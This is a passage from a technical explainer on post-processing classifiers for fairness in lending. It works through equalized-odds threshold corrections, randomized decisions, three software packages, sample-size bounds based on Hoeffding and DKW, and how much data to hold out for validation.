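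Suppose the lender obtains the scores behind its labels and learns that the first model approved everyone who scored above 0.5. Raising the women's threshold to 0.55 would move them from (0.25, 0.85) to (0.20, 0.80). Lowering the men's threshold to 0.45 would move them from (0.10, 0.70) to (0.30, 0.90), and the midpoint between those is also (0.20, 0.80). So the lender uses 0.55 for women, approves all men above 0.5, and approves half of the men between 0.45 and 0.5 at random. This reduces the gap to zero and leaves the error at 20%.

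Achieving equality adds no errors here because half of the people in each band repay, so approving them causes as many errors as refusing them. These numbers are convenient, but whenever scores are close to true probabilities, people near 0.5 are about as likely to repay as not, and small shifts of the threshold change the error very little. The label correction added more errors because it reversed decisions without information about which ones were close.

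Whether the lender needs to mix thresholds depends partly on the criterion. For equal opportunity, two fixed thresholds are enough if each group's curve is continuous, because every true positive rate then has a matching threshold. In a finite sample the rates move in small jumps, so an exact match may still need a little mixing. For equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues found that fixed thresholds are always enough when the groups' curves follow the same path, even if they reach each point at different thresholds. This happens, for instance, when the groups' score distributions differ only by a constant shift that is the same for both true outcomes.

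At the other extreme, one group's curve may lie entirely above another's. The fair point is then on the lower curve, and the lender must make less accurate decisions about the better-predicted group. An example in the Fairlearn toolkit's user guide predicts hospital readmission and equalizes odds across racial groups. The model was best at ranking Asian patients by risk. To move their rates to the common point, the fitted rule ignores the score for about 44% of them and predicts readmission at random, with a probability of 51%. The guide calls this "leveling down" because it worsens results for one group without improving them for any other.

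Fairlearn's coin toss can affect any Asian patient, including those with the highest scores. Based on the guide's figures, a patient with the highest score has a 78% chance of a positive prediction, and one with the lowest score has a 23% chance. Mixing two thresholds, as Hardt and colleagues do, could achieve the same group rates while always giving the top scores a positive prediction and the bottom scores a negative one. The two rules would have the same gap and the same error, but they would randomize predictions for different patients.

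### Allowing a small gap

Exact equality is rarely worth insisting on, since even a rule with a gap of zero on the validation set will have some gap among new applicants. Cruz and Hardt extended the method to allow a gap of up to r. Their program chooses a point for each group instead of a single common point:

minimize the sum over groups of [ c₁ · P(A = a, Y = 0) · FPR for a + c₂ · P(A = a, Y = 1) · (1 − TPR for a) ]

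subject to:

- each group's point (FPR, TPR) lies in the convex hull of its ROC curve
- for every pair of groups, the false positive rates differ by at most r
- for every pair of groups, the true positive rates differ by at most r

Here c₁ is the cost of a false positive and c₂ is the cost of a false negative. Because a validation set is finite, each hull is a polygon, and linear inequalities can express the requirement that a point lie inside it. The problem is therefore still a linear program, now with two unknowns per group. The lender then looks up the threshold, or the mixture of two thresholds, that produces each group's point.

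The program also handles hard labels, for which the hull is the part of the quadrilateral above the diagonal. In the lender example, the best solution reverses the same share of the men's refusals and of the women's approvals:

share reversed = (0.15 − r) / 1.15

error = 0.20 + 0.261 · (0.15 − r)

At r = 0 the share is 3/23, as before. At r = 0.05 it is 2/23, which puts men at (0.178, 0.726) and women at (0.228, 0.776), exactly 0.05 apart in both rates. The error is then 22.6%. Each percentage point of gap that the lender removes lowers accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point.

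The table compares the corrections so far. The last column counts the applicants, out of 9,200, whose decision depends on a random draw.

| Correction | Gap | Error | Subject to a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 20.0% | 0 |
| Labels, exact equality | 0 | 23.9% | 5,290 |
| Labels, r = 0.05 | 0.05 | 22.6% | 5,290 |
| Scores, exact equality | 0 | 20.0% | 920 |
| Scores, fixed thresholds of 0.5 for men and 0.55 for women | 0.10 | 20.0% | 0 |

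A tolerance can remove the need for randomness. Cruz and Hardt give an example with scores in which exact equality forces the lender to randomize some decisions, but at r = 0.05 each group's best point is on the edge of its own hull and fixed thresholds are enough. With hard labels, the lender still has to randomize at any r between 0 and 0.15, because without randomness it can only choose among the four corners. It reverses fewer decisions than under exact equality, but the same 5,290 people are still subject to a random draw.

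### Randomized decisions and the objection to them

Randomness is hard to avoid if a lender wants exact equality. Woodworth and colleagues note that for many populations and classes of models, the only deterministic rules that satisfy equalized odds may be constant ones, such as approving everyone. *Attainability and Optimality* gives the exact condition for a deterministic rule to satisfy equalized odds. The kinds of applicant the rule approves in each group must make up exactly the same share of repayers in both groups, and the same must be true for defaulters. Fitting a classifier for accuracy does not ensure that it meets this condition.

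The objection is that a lottery treats identical applicants differently. Suppose two men with the same finances apply, the first model refuses both, and the correction gives one of them a loan. The lender can't give the other a reason based on his application. Among the women, 255 who would have repaid lose, by chance, a loan that the first model had approved. *Attainability and Optimality* raises this concern for high-stakes decisions and attributes it to equalized odds itself, which constrains group rates but not what happens to an individual. Fairlearn's guide also warns that giving people a positive prediction by chance is unacceptable in some settings.

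One reply, which only works within a group, is that the two men did receive the same treatment, a 3/23 chance each. A well-known definition of individual fairness by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, which Hardt and colleagues discuss, requires similar people to receive similar probabilities of each outcome, and a lottery can satisfy that. But a woman whom the first model refuses has no chance, however similar she is to the two men. That difference comes from using the group in the decision, and fixed group thresholds create it too, so an objection to it applies to the whole correction and not just to the lottery.

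Another reply is that fixed thresholds are also arbitrary. An applicant with a score of 0.501 gets a loan and one with 0.499 does not, although the score is far too imprecise to justify the distinction. A lottery among people close to the threshold arguably reflects this imprecision better. This is a good defence of randomizing within a narrow band, such as the one between 0.45 and 0.5, but not of a label correction, which is as likely to take a loan from a woman with a score of 0.95 as from one with 0.51.

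Randomness also causes practical problems. *Attainability and Optimality* warns that people may use a randomized rule in ways that make it deterministic again. For example, a loan officer could rerun a refused application until it passes. In the worked example, a refused man who could apply five times would have about a 50% chance of getting a loan at least once. The lender should make one draw per applicant, store it, and reuse it if the same person applies again. It should also not reset the random number generator to the same seed before each applicant, because everyone would then receive the same draw.

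For decisions as consequential as loans, the lender should start with scores and fixed group thresholds, and accept a small gap if that avoids a lottery. If it can't bring the gap within its tolerance, it can randomize between two thresholds that are close together. It should randomly reverse hard labels only as a last resort, when a vendor's model outputs nothing else. As the previous section showed, hard labels can also discard information that a fair rule needs.

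### Software

Three Python packages implement these corrections, and they differ in ways that affect the result.

Cruz and Hardt's package, *error-parity*, is hosted on GitHub under the account socialfoundations. It takes any model that outputs scores, computes each group's ROC curve and convex hull, and solves the relaxed program. It can enforce equalized odds, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates or demographic parity. It does not retrain the first model, so a lender can pass it the frozen model and the validation set directly. *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer*, in the package documentation, describes separate costs for false positives and false negatives, which a lender with expensive defaults needs. The tolerance defaults to zero. By default the package measures the gap as the larger of the two differences in rates, as this example does. An optional setting adds the two differences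 together instead, which makes a tolerance of 0.05 stricter. The package can also report the gap and cost of its solution, but these are theoretical values from the data used to fit the correction, so they don't replace a check on the test set.

Fairlearn's version, ThresholdOptimizer, also works on scores by default and chooses thresholds for each group, mixing them where necessary. According to Fairlearn's reference documentation, version 0.13.0 adds a tolerance for every criterion except equalized odds, which the tool still enforces exactly. Under equalized odds, the user can maximize only accuracy or balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) and cannot set costs. The default criterion is demographic parity, so the user has to select equalized odds for the two-stage method. By default, the tool also retrains the first model on the data it receives, which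 would fit both stages to the same people. Setting "prefit" to true prevents this, so the lender can pass in the validation set.

AIF360, which IBM originally developed, implements the four-probability correction for hard labels. IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018) handles two groups and enforces exact equality. It maximizes the difference between the true and false positive rates, summed over the groups. When half of the applicants repay, this is the same as minimizing the error, and the code would reproduce the worked example. The two goals can lead to different corrections when most applicants repay.

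A more serious problem arises when the lender applies the correction, because the AIF360 code works on a batch of applicants instead of making a separate draw for each person. It multiplies the number of refusals or approvals in each group by the required share, rounds down, and reverses that many decisions. With a share of 3/23, a batch needs at least eight refused men before the code approves any of them. A lender that processes applications one at a time would get the first model's decisions back unchanged, with the full gap of 0.15, even though a test on a large batch had shown a gap near zero. The lender can fix this by using the four fitted probabilities to make a separate draw for each applicant.

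AIF360 also gets little maintenance. Version 0.6.1 (AIF360, 2024) came out in April 2024 and was still the newest in May 2026, according to the package tracker DepScope. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, a page in an open-source index, lists two code changes in a year. For R users, mlr3fairness' *Equalized Odds Debiasing* offers a similar correction that randomly flips predictions.

Of the three Python packages, only error-parity can take a lender's scores and directly enforce equalized odds within a tolerance.

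## Why the fairness guarantee does not depend on the first model's complexity

The lender fits the correction on a validation set, but the gap must also stay small among new applicants. Woodworth and colleagues proved that it does, within a margin that depends on the number of people in each cell of the validation set, not on the first model's complexity. For hard labels, the proof uses only some algebra and one standard inequality.

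### A frozen model is a coin with a fixed bias

For one cell, such as men who would repay, let γ be the share of all such men in the population that the first model approves. The lender doesn't know γ, only γ̂, the share the model approves among the men in the validation set who repaid.

Once training has ended, the model is a fixed rule that assigns a yes or a no to every possible applicant, and the validation set played no part in training it. The model's decisions on 2,000 men drawn at random from this cell are therefore like 2,000 independent flips of a coin that lands heads with probability γ. This is true of a scorecard with ten parameters and of a network with a trillion. In this cell, the two models can differ only in the value of γ.

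The same reasoning fails on the training set because training fitted the rule to those people. Laakom and colleagues derive a bound on fairness overfitting, first for demographic parity, that grows with the mutual information between the fitted model and the data, a measure of how much can be learned about one from the other. For data not used in training, the mutual information is zero, and so is the bound.

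Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m independent flips can stray from the coin's true probability:

P( |γ̂ − γ| > t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²)

It holds for every value of γ. The lender has four coins, one for each cell, and wants all four estimates to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one of them is off by more than t is at most the sum of the four separate chances, or 8 exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to 5% and solving for t gives

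t = √( ln(8 / 0.05) / (2m) )

With 2,000 people in each cell, t is 0.036, so the lender can be 95% confident that all four of the first model's rates are within 3.6 percentage points of their true values.

### One bound for every correction

The lender also needs the corrected rates to be accurate, but it chose the correction using the validation set. This seems to allow overfitting again, since there are infinitely many possible corrections and one might look fair on that set by chance.

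The formula for the corrected rates rules this out. With p₁ and p₀ as a group's chances of a loan after the first model approves and refuses, it rearranges to

corrected rate = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)γ

The lender's estimate is the same expression with γ̂ in place of γ. Subtracting one from the other gives

estimated rate − true rate = (p₁ − p₀)(γ̂ − γ)

Since p₁ and p₀ are probabilities, their difference lies between −1 and 1, so the error in the corrected rate is never larger than the error in γ. If all four estimates are within 0.036 of their true values, the estimated rate of every possible correction is too, including the one the lender picked after seeing the data. The lender can try as many corrections as it likes, because their rates all depend on the same four averages.

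The gap compares two rates, each of which may be off by t, so

true gap ≤ measured gap + 2t

which is the measured gap plus 0.071 (t is 0.0356 before rounding).

Suppose the first model's rates in the worked example came from a validation set with 2,000 people in each cell. In the exact label correction, p₁ − p₀ is 20/23 for both groups, so the margin shrinks to 20/23 of 0.071, or 0.062. The measured gap is zero, so the true gap is at most 0.062. A gap that large is very unlikely because the estimates would have to be off in opposite directions, with the first model's true false positive rate at, say, 0.136 for men and 0.214 for women instead of the measured 0.10 and 0.25. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, whereas a normal approximation with these rates puts the 95% limit at about 0.024.

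A lender that must promise a specific limit should subtract the margin from that limit before fitting the correction. To promise a true gap of at most 0.10 with 95% confidence, the lender in this example would fit the correction with a tolerance of 0.10 − 0.071 = 0.029. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, call a classifier (α, δ)-fair if its unfairness is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. They point out that earlier methods typically achieve this only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

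The argument depends on the correction being simple. If the correction also used the applicant's postcode, the corrected rate in a cell would depend on how many people in the cell live in each postcode and how many of them the model approves. With 1,000 postcodes, the lender would have to estimate thousands of averages from the same 8,000 people, and a correction could fit the errors in those estimates. Adding groups has a much smaller effect. With ten groups and 2,000 people in each of the twenty cells, t rises only from 0.036 to 0.041.

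### The theorem

Woodworth and colleagues state the result for n records that the lender splits in half, with P as the share of the population in the smallest cell. If nP is large enough, and if the lender sets the tolerances in both stages to about the size of the sampling error, then with probability greater than 1 − δ the corrected classifier satisfies

gap ≤ C √( ln(1/δ) / (nP) )

where C is a constant that is the same for every population and every class of first models. This is the fairness half of their Theorem 1, and it contains no measure of the first model's complexity.

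Their proof differs from the argument above in two places. First, because the number of people in each cell can't be fixed in advance, they bound the chance that a cell gets fewer than half the people expected, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the remaining cases. Second, to cover all corrections at once, they count the deterministic ones instead of using the formula for the corrected rate. Two groups allow 16 deterministic corrections, one for each way of assigning a yes or a no to the four combinations of Ŷ and A, and every randomized correction is a mixture of these. A bound on the errors of all 16 also holds for their mixtures, and there are 16 however complex the first model is.

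Combining their treatment of the cell counts with the formula for the corrected rate gives an explicit constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for all corrections at once,

true gap ≤ measured gap + 2 √( 2 ln(16/δ) / (nP) )

as long as nP is greater than 16 ln(8/δ). With 100,000 loans, a smallest cell of 5% and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.096. A lender that has already counted 2,500 people in its smallest cell can use the earlier formula instead and gets 0.064, because it no longer has to allow for an unlucky count.

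Woodworth and colleagues also compare correcting a model with auditing one. The amount of data needed to guarantee a gap of at most α and the amount their test needs to detect a gap of α in a given classifier both grow in proportion to 1/(α²P). A lender with enough data to test whether its model is unfair therefore has enough to correct it, up to a constant factor.

### Thresholds on a score

When the first model outputs a score, the lender chooses thresholds instead of four probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a threshold the lender picks before seeing the data, but here the lender picks from infinitely many thresholds afterward.

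The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers all thresholds together. For each threshold, compare the share of the m people in a cell who score above it with the share in the population. In the two-sided form that *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses, the inequality is

P( largest difference over all thresholds > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for one threshold, so the earlier numbers still apply. With 2,000 people in each cell and 95% confidence, the measured rates at every threshold are within 0.036 of the true rates in all four cells, and the true gap exceeds the measured one by at most 0.071 for any pair of group thresholds. Mixing two thresholds at random gives a weighted average of their rates, so the same bounds apply.

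The error bound for infinitely many thresholds at once can be as tight as the bound for one, because two nearby thresholds disagree only about the few people who score between them, so their errors are nearly equal. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a bound of this kind in 1956, and Massart found the best constant in 1990. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, proves it by gradually lowering the threshold. If 1,400 of the scores lie below one threshold, the number below a lower threshold behaves like the number of heads in 1,400 flips of a biased coin. A suitably scaled version of the count is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current one. Doob's inequality limits the chance that such a process becomes large at any point as the threshold falls.

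We can also see directly why the model doesn't matter. If we replace each person's score with its percentile among everyone in the same cell of the population, people stay in the same order, so the lender can still reach the same decisions. If no two people have the same score, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100, whichever model produced the scores.

*FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) builds an algorithm on this fact. Suppose the lender sets the men's threshold at the 600th lowest score among 2,000 men who repaid. The share of all repaying men who score below it then follows a Beta(600, 1401) distribution, with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of about one percentage point. This allows narrower margins than the DKW inequality. However, *FaiREE* states its guarantee for each pair of group thresholds separately, but its algorithm uses the same data to choose the pair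 with the lowest estimated error. The DKW inequality covers that choice because it holds for all pairs at once.

Other researchers have used the same approach in different settings. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) applies the DKW inequality to both groups' cutoffs together, for an arbitrary scoring function. In *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (2025), Hu, Xue and colleagues prove a fairness guarantee for group thresholds when each person's features are an entire curve, which has infinitely many dimensions. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) aims for demographic parity in models that predict a number. Its bound shrinks with the square root of the smaller group's size and holds for any base model. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) also gives a bound on fairness violations that does not depend on the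 initial model's quality.

### What happens with the first stage alone

Suppose the lender skips the correction and relies on a fairness constraint in training. The search may return a classifier that looks fair only by chance, so a guarantee has to cover the whole class. The bound that Woodworth and colleagues give for the first stage, in their Lemma 3, is

gap ≤ α + C √( (VC + ln(1/δ)) / (nP) )

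where α is the tolerance in training and VC is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of people for whom the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For linear classifiers with 20 features, it is 21.

With 100,000 loans, a smallest cell of 5% and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.07 for those linear classifiers and 14 for a class with a VC dimension of one million. No gap can exceed 1, so the bound for the larger class is useless unless C is very small. The square root in the two-stage bound is 0.024 for both classes. Later bounds for training under a fairness constraint also grow with complexity. The bound in *FedFACT* (2025), for training across separate data holders, contains the VC dimension. The bound in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a similar term for models that output probabilities.

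These are only upper bounds, and large networks often do much better on new data than their VC dimension suggests. Woodworth and colleagues therefore constructed a case in which a larger class does lead to a larger gap (their Theorem 2). Each classifier in their example copies a single yes-or-no feature. Suppose that the smallest cell is women who would repay, who make up 5% of applicants.

- **One fair classifier.** The first feature is wrong for 10% of the people in every cell. The classifier that copies it has an error of 10% and a gap of zero.
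- **Many unfair classifiers.** Every other feature is right about everyone except women who would repay. It is wrong about each of those women with probability 10%, independently of the other features. A classifier that copies such a feature has an error of only 0.5%, but it approves all repaying men and 90% of repaying women, so its gap is 0.10.

Now suppose the first stage trains on 1,000 records, including 50 women who repaid. The fair classifier will make about 100 errors on these records. An unfair classifier will make none if its feature is right about all 50 women, which has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or 1 in 194. A classifier with no errors on the sample also has no gap there, so it satisfies even the strictest fairness constraint and is more accurate on the sample than the fair classifier. With 1,000 unfair classifiers in the class, the chance that at least one makes no errors is 99.4%.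 The first stage then returns a classifier with a measured gap of zero and a true gap of 0.10.

Larger gaps can go unnoticed in the same way if the class is larger. The table keeps the same 50 women and varies how often the unfair features are wrong about them.

| True gap of each unfair classifier | Chance that a given one makes no errors on the sample | Number needed for an even chance that at least one makes none |
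|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 in 194 | about 135 |
| 0.20 | 1 in 70,000 | about 49,000 |
| 0.30 | 1 in 56 million | about 39 million |

Each additional ten points requires several hundred times as many classifiers, so the gap grows only with the logarithm of their number. But a class doubles in size with every yes-or-no setting that a developer adds, and 26 settings are enough for 67 million classifiers. In general, for a class of k classifiers and m records in the first stage, Woodworth and colleagues find that with probability at least one half the true gap is at least

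3 ln( (k − 1)/5 ) / (4mP)

Their proof treats the classifiers' errors as independent, which is true only when the number of repaying women in the sample is fixed, as it is in the table. This slip affects the constant but not the logarithmic growth.

The construction is artificial, but it shows that no proof could remove complexity from the guarantee for the first stage alone. It doesn't confirm the size of the upper bound, because doubling the data halves this lower bound but reduces the upper bound's sampling term by only about 30%.

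A correction on fresh data fixes this problem. Among 2,000 new women who repaid, the chosen classifier refuses about 200, so the lender can see the gap. The lender can remove it by refusing a tenth of the men the classifier approves. The corrected rule then refuses 10% of repayers in both groups and approves no defaulters. It is still more accurate than the fair classifier, which is wrong about 10% of repayers and 10% of defaulters.

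### What the guarantee covers

The 95% refers to the random draw of the validation set. For any first model, at most 5% of validation sets will be so unrepresentative that the true gap exceeds the measured gap by more than the margin. A lender cannot tell from its validation set alone whether it has drawn one of these.

The guarantee applies to average rates over each cell of the population. In a month with only 60 women who would repay, the share who get loans will often differ from the long-run rate by five points or more. Rates can also differ within a group. If the corrected rule approves 74% of women who would repay, it might approve 90% of the younger two-thirds and 42% of the older third. The guarantee does not limit this difference because it covers only the groups that the lender used to fit the correction.

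The guarantee requires new applicants to come from the same population as the validation set. If the lender starts advertising to students, the first model's rates among repaying men may change, and the old estimates of γ then no longer apply. Past loans can also be a poor sample of applicants, because a lender sees repayment only for people it approved. A guarantee based on past borrowers covers people like them, but it may not hold for applicants the lender would once have refused.

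The lender must also finalize the first model before looking at the validation set. If the lender uses that set to choose features, settings or when to stop training, the set becomes part of the first stage, and γ̂ is no longer the average of independent coin flips.

The lender needs to measure the gap using people's recorded groups and outcomes. Zhang and colleagues study an attribute-blind correction, which instead uses models to estimate each person's group and outcome from the features. Their bound on unfairness includes those models' errors, so with their method a poor first model can weaken the fairness guarantee.

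The fairness guarantee does not ensure that the decisions are accurate. A first model that approves people at random gets the same margin of 0.071 as an excellent one, and a correction that refuses everyone has a fairness gap of zero. Accuracy still depends on the first model, and the accuracy part of Theorem 1 contains the VC dimension.

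## How much data to hold out

The guarantee's margin shrinks as the validation set grows, so a lender can choose the margin it wants and work out how many people it needs. Let g be the margin, the most by which the true gap may exceed the measured one. The bound from the previous section, solved for the number of people m in each of the four cells, gives at 95% confidence

m = 2 ln(160) / g² ≈ 10.15 / g²

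Halving the margin quadruples the number of people.

| Margin g | People needed in each cell | Random sample needed if the smallest cell is 1% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,015 | 101,500 |
| 0.05 | 4,060 | 406,000 |
| 0.02 | 25,400 | 2.5 million |

### The smallest cell governs

Suppose women make up 10% of a lender's applicants, and 10% of both men and women default. Women who default are then 1% of applicants. A random sample of 406,000 applicants contains about 4,060 of these women and about 329,000 men who repay, which is far more men than the lender needs. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) likewise measures the data needed for a demographic parity audit by the minimum number of people from each group, not by the total.

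The figure of 406,000 is on the safe side, because it treats every cell as if it were as small as the smallest. The difference in false positive rates depends only on the men and women who default. If the sample has m₀ of these men and m₁ of these women, the margin is

g = 1.593 · ( 1/√m₀ + 1/√m₁ )

Men who default are 9% of applicants, so the lender can estimate their rate much more precisely than the women's. A random sample of about 180,000 applicants, including 1,800 women and 16,200 men who defaulted, is enough for a margin of 0.05. But the lender needs at least 1,015 women who defaulted, however many men it adds, because with 1,015 the uncertainty in the women's rate alone is 0.05.

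With ten groups, the lender needs 13.4/g² people per cell, or about 5,350 for a margin of 0.05. The total sample needed grows much faster than the number per cell, because there are now twenty cells to fill and some may be tiny. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) face an extreme version of this problem in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. Their correction equalizes predictions between groups at each level of a continuous trait, such as a student's ability, so they cut the trait into intervals and correct each one separately. Their bound on unfairness shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about eight times the data. They warn against cutting too finely when samples are small or groups are unbalanced, because some cells may be empty.

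### Sampling by cell

A lender that already has repayment records can draw 4,060 people at random from each cell instead of using a random validation set. That makes 16,240 people in all, one twenty-fifth of 406,000. The lender still needs records of 4,060 women who defaulted, but it can keep the other 390,000 loans for training. The guarantee still holds because it applies to each cell separately. It requires a random draw within each cell, but the cells can be in any proportion.

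If the lender has data on few women who defaulted, it can make up for some of the shortage by including more men who defaulted. By the formula above, 1,700 women and 20,000 men who defaulted give about the same margin as 4,060 of each.

Sampling by cell requires knowing the outcomes in advance. A hospital that has to pay doctors to review each chart can't select patients by diagnosis beforehand, but it can sample by group. In the lender's case, a sample of 81,200 people, half women and half men, would contain about 4,060 defaulters of each sex. Oversampling a rare group differs from ordinary stratified sampling, which draws from each group roughly in proportion to its size, as one of the baselines in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) does. Proportional sampling stops the groups' shares from drifting by chance, but it gives small groups no extra people.

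After sampling by cell, the lender has to reweight the data. The true and false positive rates need no adjustment, since each is an average within one cell. The overall error does, because it depends on how common each cell is among applicants. Each record's weight is

weight = cell's share of applicants / cell's share of the sample

With four equal cells, a man who repaid gets a weight of 0.81/0.25 = 3.24 and a woman who defaulted gets 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. Applicants in the other two cells get 0.36. The lender can estimate the share of applicants in each cell from all its records, including the training set.

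Skipping this step can change which rule the program chooses. Suppose the first model has the same error rates as in the worked example. On the unweighted sample, half of the people repay, so the program chooses the same corner as before, with a false positive rate of 21.7% and a true positive rate of 73.9%. Among real applicants, 90% of whom repay, that rule makes the wrong decision 25.7% of the time. With the right weights, the program chooses to approve everyone, which is wrong 10% of the time.

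Approving everyone is the correct answer if a default costs no more than a missed good loan, though the lender may not have intended it. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, found the same behaviour on synthetic data with three possible outcomes. When their program minimized the plain error rate, 30% of the corrected classifiers never predicted at least one of the outcomes. When it gave every cell equal importance, that share fell to 0.2%. A lender that wants to avoid such a rule should enter the real cost of a default, since leaving the sample unweighted assumes that a default costs the same as a missed good loan.

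### Detecting a gap takes as much data as correcting it

These numbers may seem high for a correction with four parameters, but merely finding out whether a model is unfair takes a similar amount of data. Woodworth and colleagues analyse a simple test that flags a classifier if its gap in the sample exceeds α/2. Their Lemma 1 covers a random sample of n people in which the smallest cell has a population share of P. If

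n > 16 ln(32/δ) / (α²P)

then with probability greater than 1 − δ the test gives the right answer in two cases: it passes a classifier whose true gap is zero, and it flags one whose true gap is α or more. A classifier in between may go either way.

With δ = 0.05, the lemma requires an average of about 103/α² people in the smallest cell. For a gap of 0.05, that is 41,400, ten times the 4,060 needed for the correction. Most of the difference comes from how the two problems are set up. The test's cutoff lies halfway between 0 and α, so the sampling error can be only half as large, which quadruples the number of people required. The lemma also allows for a draw in which the smallest cell has half as many people as expected, which doubles the requirement.

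The ratio of ten is therefore not a general rule, and a sharper analysis could reduce both numbers. But both grow with 1/(α²P) (see the previous section), so a lender that considers its validation set too small to fit a correction should also doubt any audit based on the same data.

An outside auditor needs data too, even with access to the model's internal workings. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to estimate the demographic parity gaps of 1,650 small classifiers. More queries and larger auditing networks improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internal workings did.

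### Ordinary confidence intervals are narrower

The formula 10.15/g² holds whatever the first model's error rates are, so it requires more data than an ordinary confidence interval, which uses the measured rates and a normal approximation. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) describes intervals of this kind for the difference between two groups' true positive rates. In the worked example with 2,000 people per cell, the guaranteed margin was 0.062 and the normal approximation gave 0.024. To reduce that correction's margin to 0.05, the lender would need about 3,070 people per cell by the guaranteed bound and about 470 by the approximation.

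The approximation is unreliable in small cells and for rates near 0 or 1. If a model approves all 30 women who repaid, the textbook interval for women's true positive rate has zero width, at 100%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) therefore uses Bayesian inference for small groups. It also shows that a fixed limit on the measured gap can mislead. One small group's gap exceeded the limit of 0.1, but the interval was too wide to conclude that there was a violation. The data for a large group clearly showed a difference even though the measured gap was within the limit.

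When the lender chooses thresholds on a score, an ordinary interval calculated afterwards on the validation set also does not account for the search that led to those thresholds, whereas the DKW bound does. The ordinary interval is safe on the test set, which the lender has not used to make any choices. A lender that only needs to be reasonably sure can plan with the smaller numbers and check the result on the test set. One that has to promise a limit to a regulator should plan with 10.15/g².

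Published audits often rely on much smaller cells. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) requires at least 30 positives and 30 negatives in each group. In its diabetes data, some true positive rates by race are based on only 43 and 31 hospital readmissions. If both rates are near 50%, a standard 95% confidence interval for their difference extends 23 percentage points in each direction. The study also ran its models at different numerical precisions, which should hardly affect the results. In one set of these tests, the pass-or-fail verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the interval included the limit of 0.05, and in none of the 43 where it did not.

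### Dividing the records

Researchers split their data in various ways. Woodworth and colleagues split theirs evenly only for simplicity, and note that the parts need not be equal. Cotter and colleagues also halved their training data, and kept a separate test set. Cruz and Hardt used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) used more data for the correction (35%) than for training the model (30%), and the remaining 35% for testing.

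A percentage is a poor guide, because the margin depends on the number of people. Cruz and Hardt's 20% is about 460,000 people in their largest dataset and about 9,800 in their smallest. A lender can work in the opposite direction:

1. Count the people in each cell across all the records.
2. Choose a margin, and set aside enough people from each cell for the correction.
3. Set aside a similar number for the test set, whose margin follows the same formula.
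4. Train the first model on everyone else.

Small validation sets can still be useful. Half of Cotter and colleagues' COMPAS training data is 2,055 defendants, so no cell could reach 4,060. They trained the model on one half and used the held-out half to enforce the constraint during training, rather than to fit a separate correction. Compared with using all the data for both purposes, this lowered the worst violation in testing from 3.8 to 0.4 percentage points on COMPAS and from 1.1 to 0.5 on the Adult income data, and it eliminated a 2.2-point violation on the crime data. The split made almost no difference on a Google dataset of business listings (7.3 points against 7.2). These are averages, so individual splits may have done worse.

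Holding out records leaves fewer for training the first model, which may make it less accurate. Cross-fitting reduces this problem. The lender divides its data into, say, five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four, so every record contributes to both stages. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) suggests this for the auxiliary models that its fairness correction needs. But the proof in the previous section doesn't directly apply, because it covers one frozen model, while cross-fitted scores come from five and the lender would probably deploy a sixth trained on all the data.

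### Demographic parity needs no outcomes

Demographic parity compares approval rates between groups, which a lender can measure without knowing who repaid. The lender can therefore run the frozen model on any applicants whose group it knows, including people with new loans and people it refused. This also avoids relying on past borrowers, who are a poor sample of applicants.

The lender now has to estimate only two rates, one per group, so it needs 2 ln(80)/g² ≈ 8.76/g² people in each group. For a margin of 0.05, that is about 3,500 men and 3,500 women. If women are 10% of applicants, a random sample of 35,000 is enough, compared with the 406,000 that the simple rule required for equalized odds.

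*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* uses this approach for models that predict a number. It fits the model on a labelled sample, then fits the correction on N unlabelled people, using only their features and groups. The correction equalizes the share of each group whose prediction falls below certain chosen values. On average, the largest violation is at most

C · ( √(1/N) + K²/N )

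where K is the number of different values that the corrected prediction can take, and C depends on the groups but not on the model. The paper suggests setting K to about the cube root of N. With 8,000 people and K = 20, the two terms are 0.011 and 0.05. The paper's own simulations use K = 201 and 4,000 people in total, which makes the second term larger than 10, so the bound promises nothing there. The corrections nevertheless reduced the differences at the chosen values.

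A lender can equalize approval rates with unlabelled data, but to choose the best common rate, it needs either some outcomes or scores that it trusts as probabilities. Equalized odds requires outcomes even if the lender trusts its scores.

### Larger corrections on small datasets

A correction has few parameters only when there are few outcomes and groups. Putzel and Lee extended the label correction to more than two outcomes, which requires a probability for every combination of group, original prediction and new prediction. With two groups, that makes 18 probabilities for three outcomes and 50 for five. Counted the same way, the lender's correction has eight, and four of them determine the rest.

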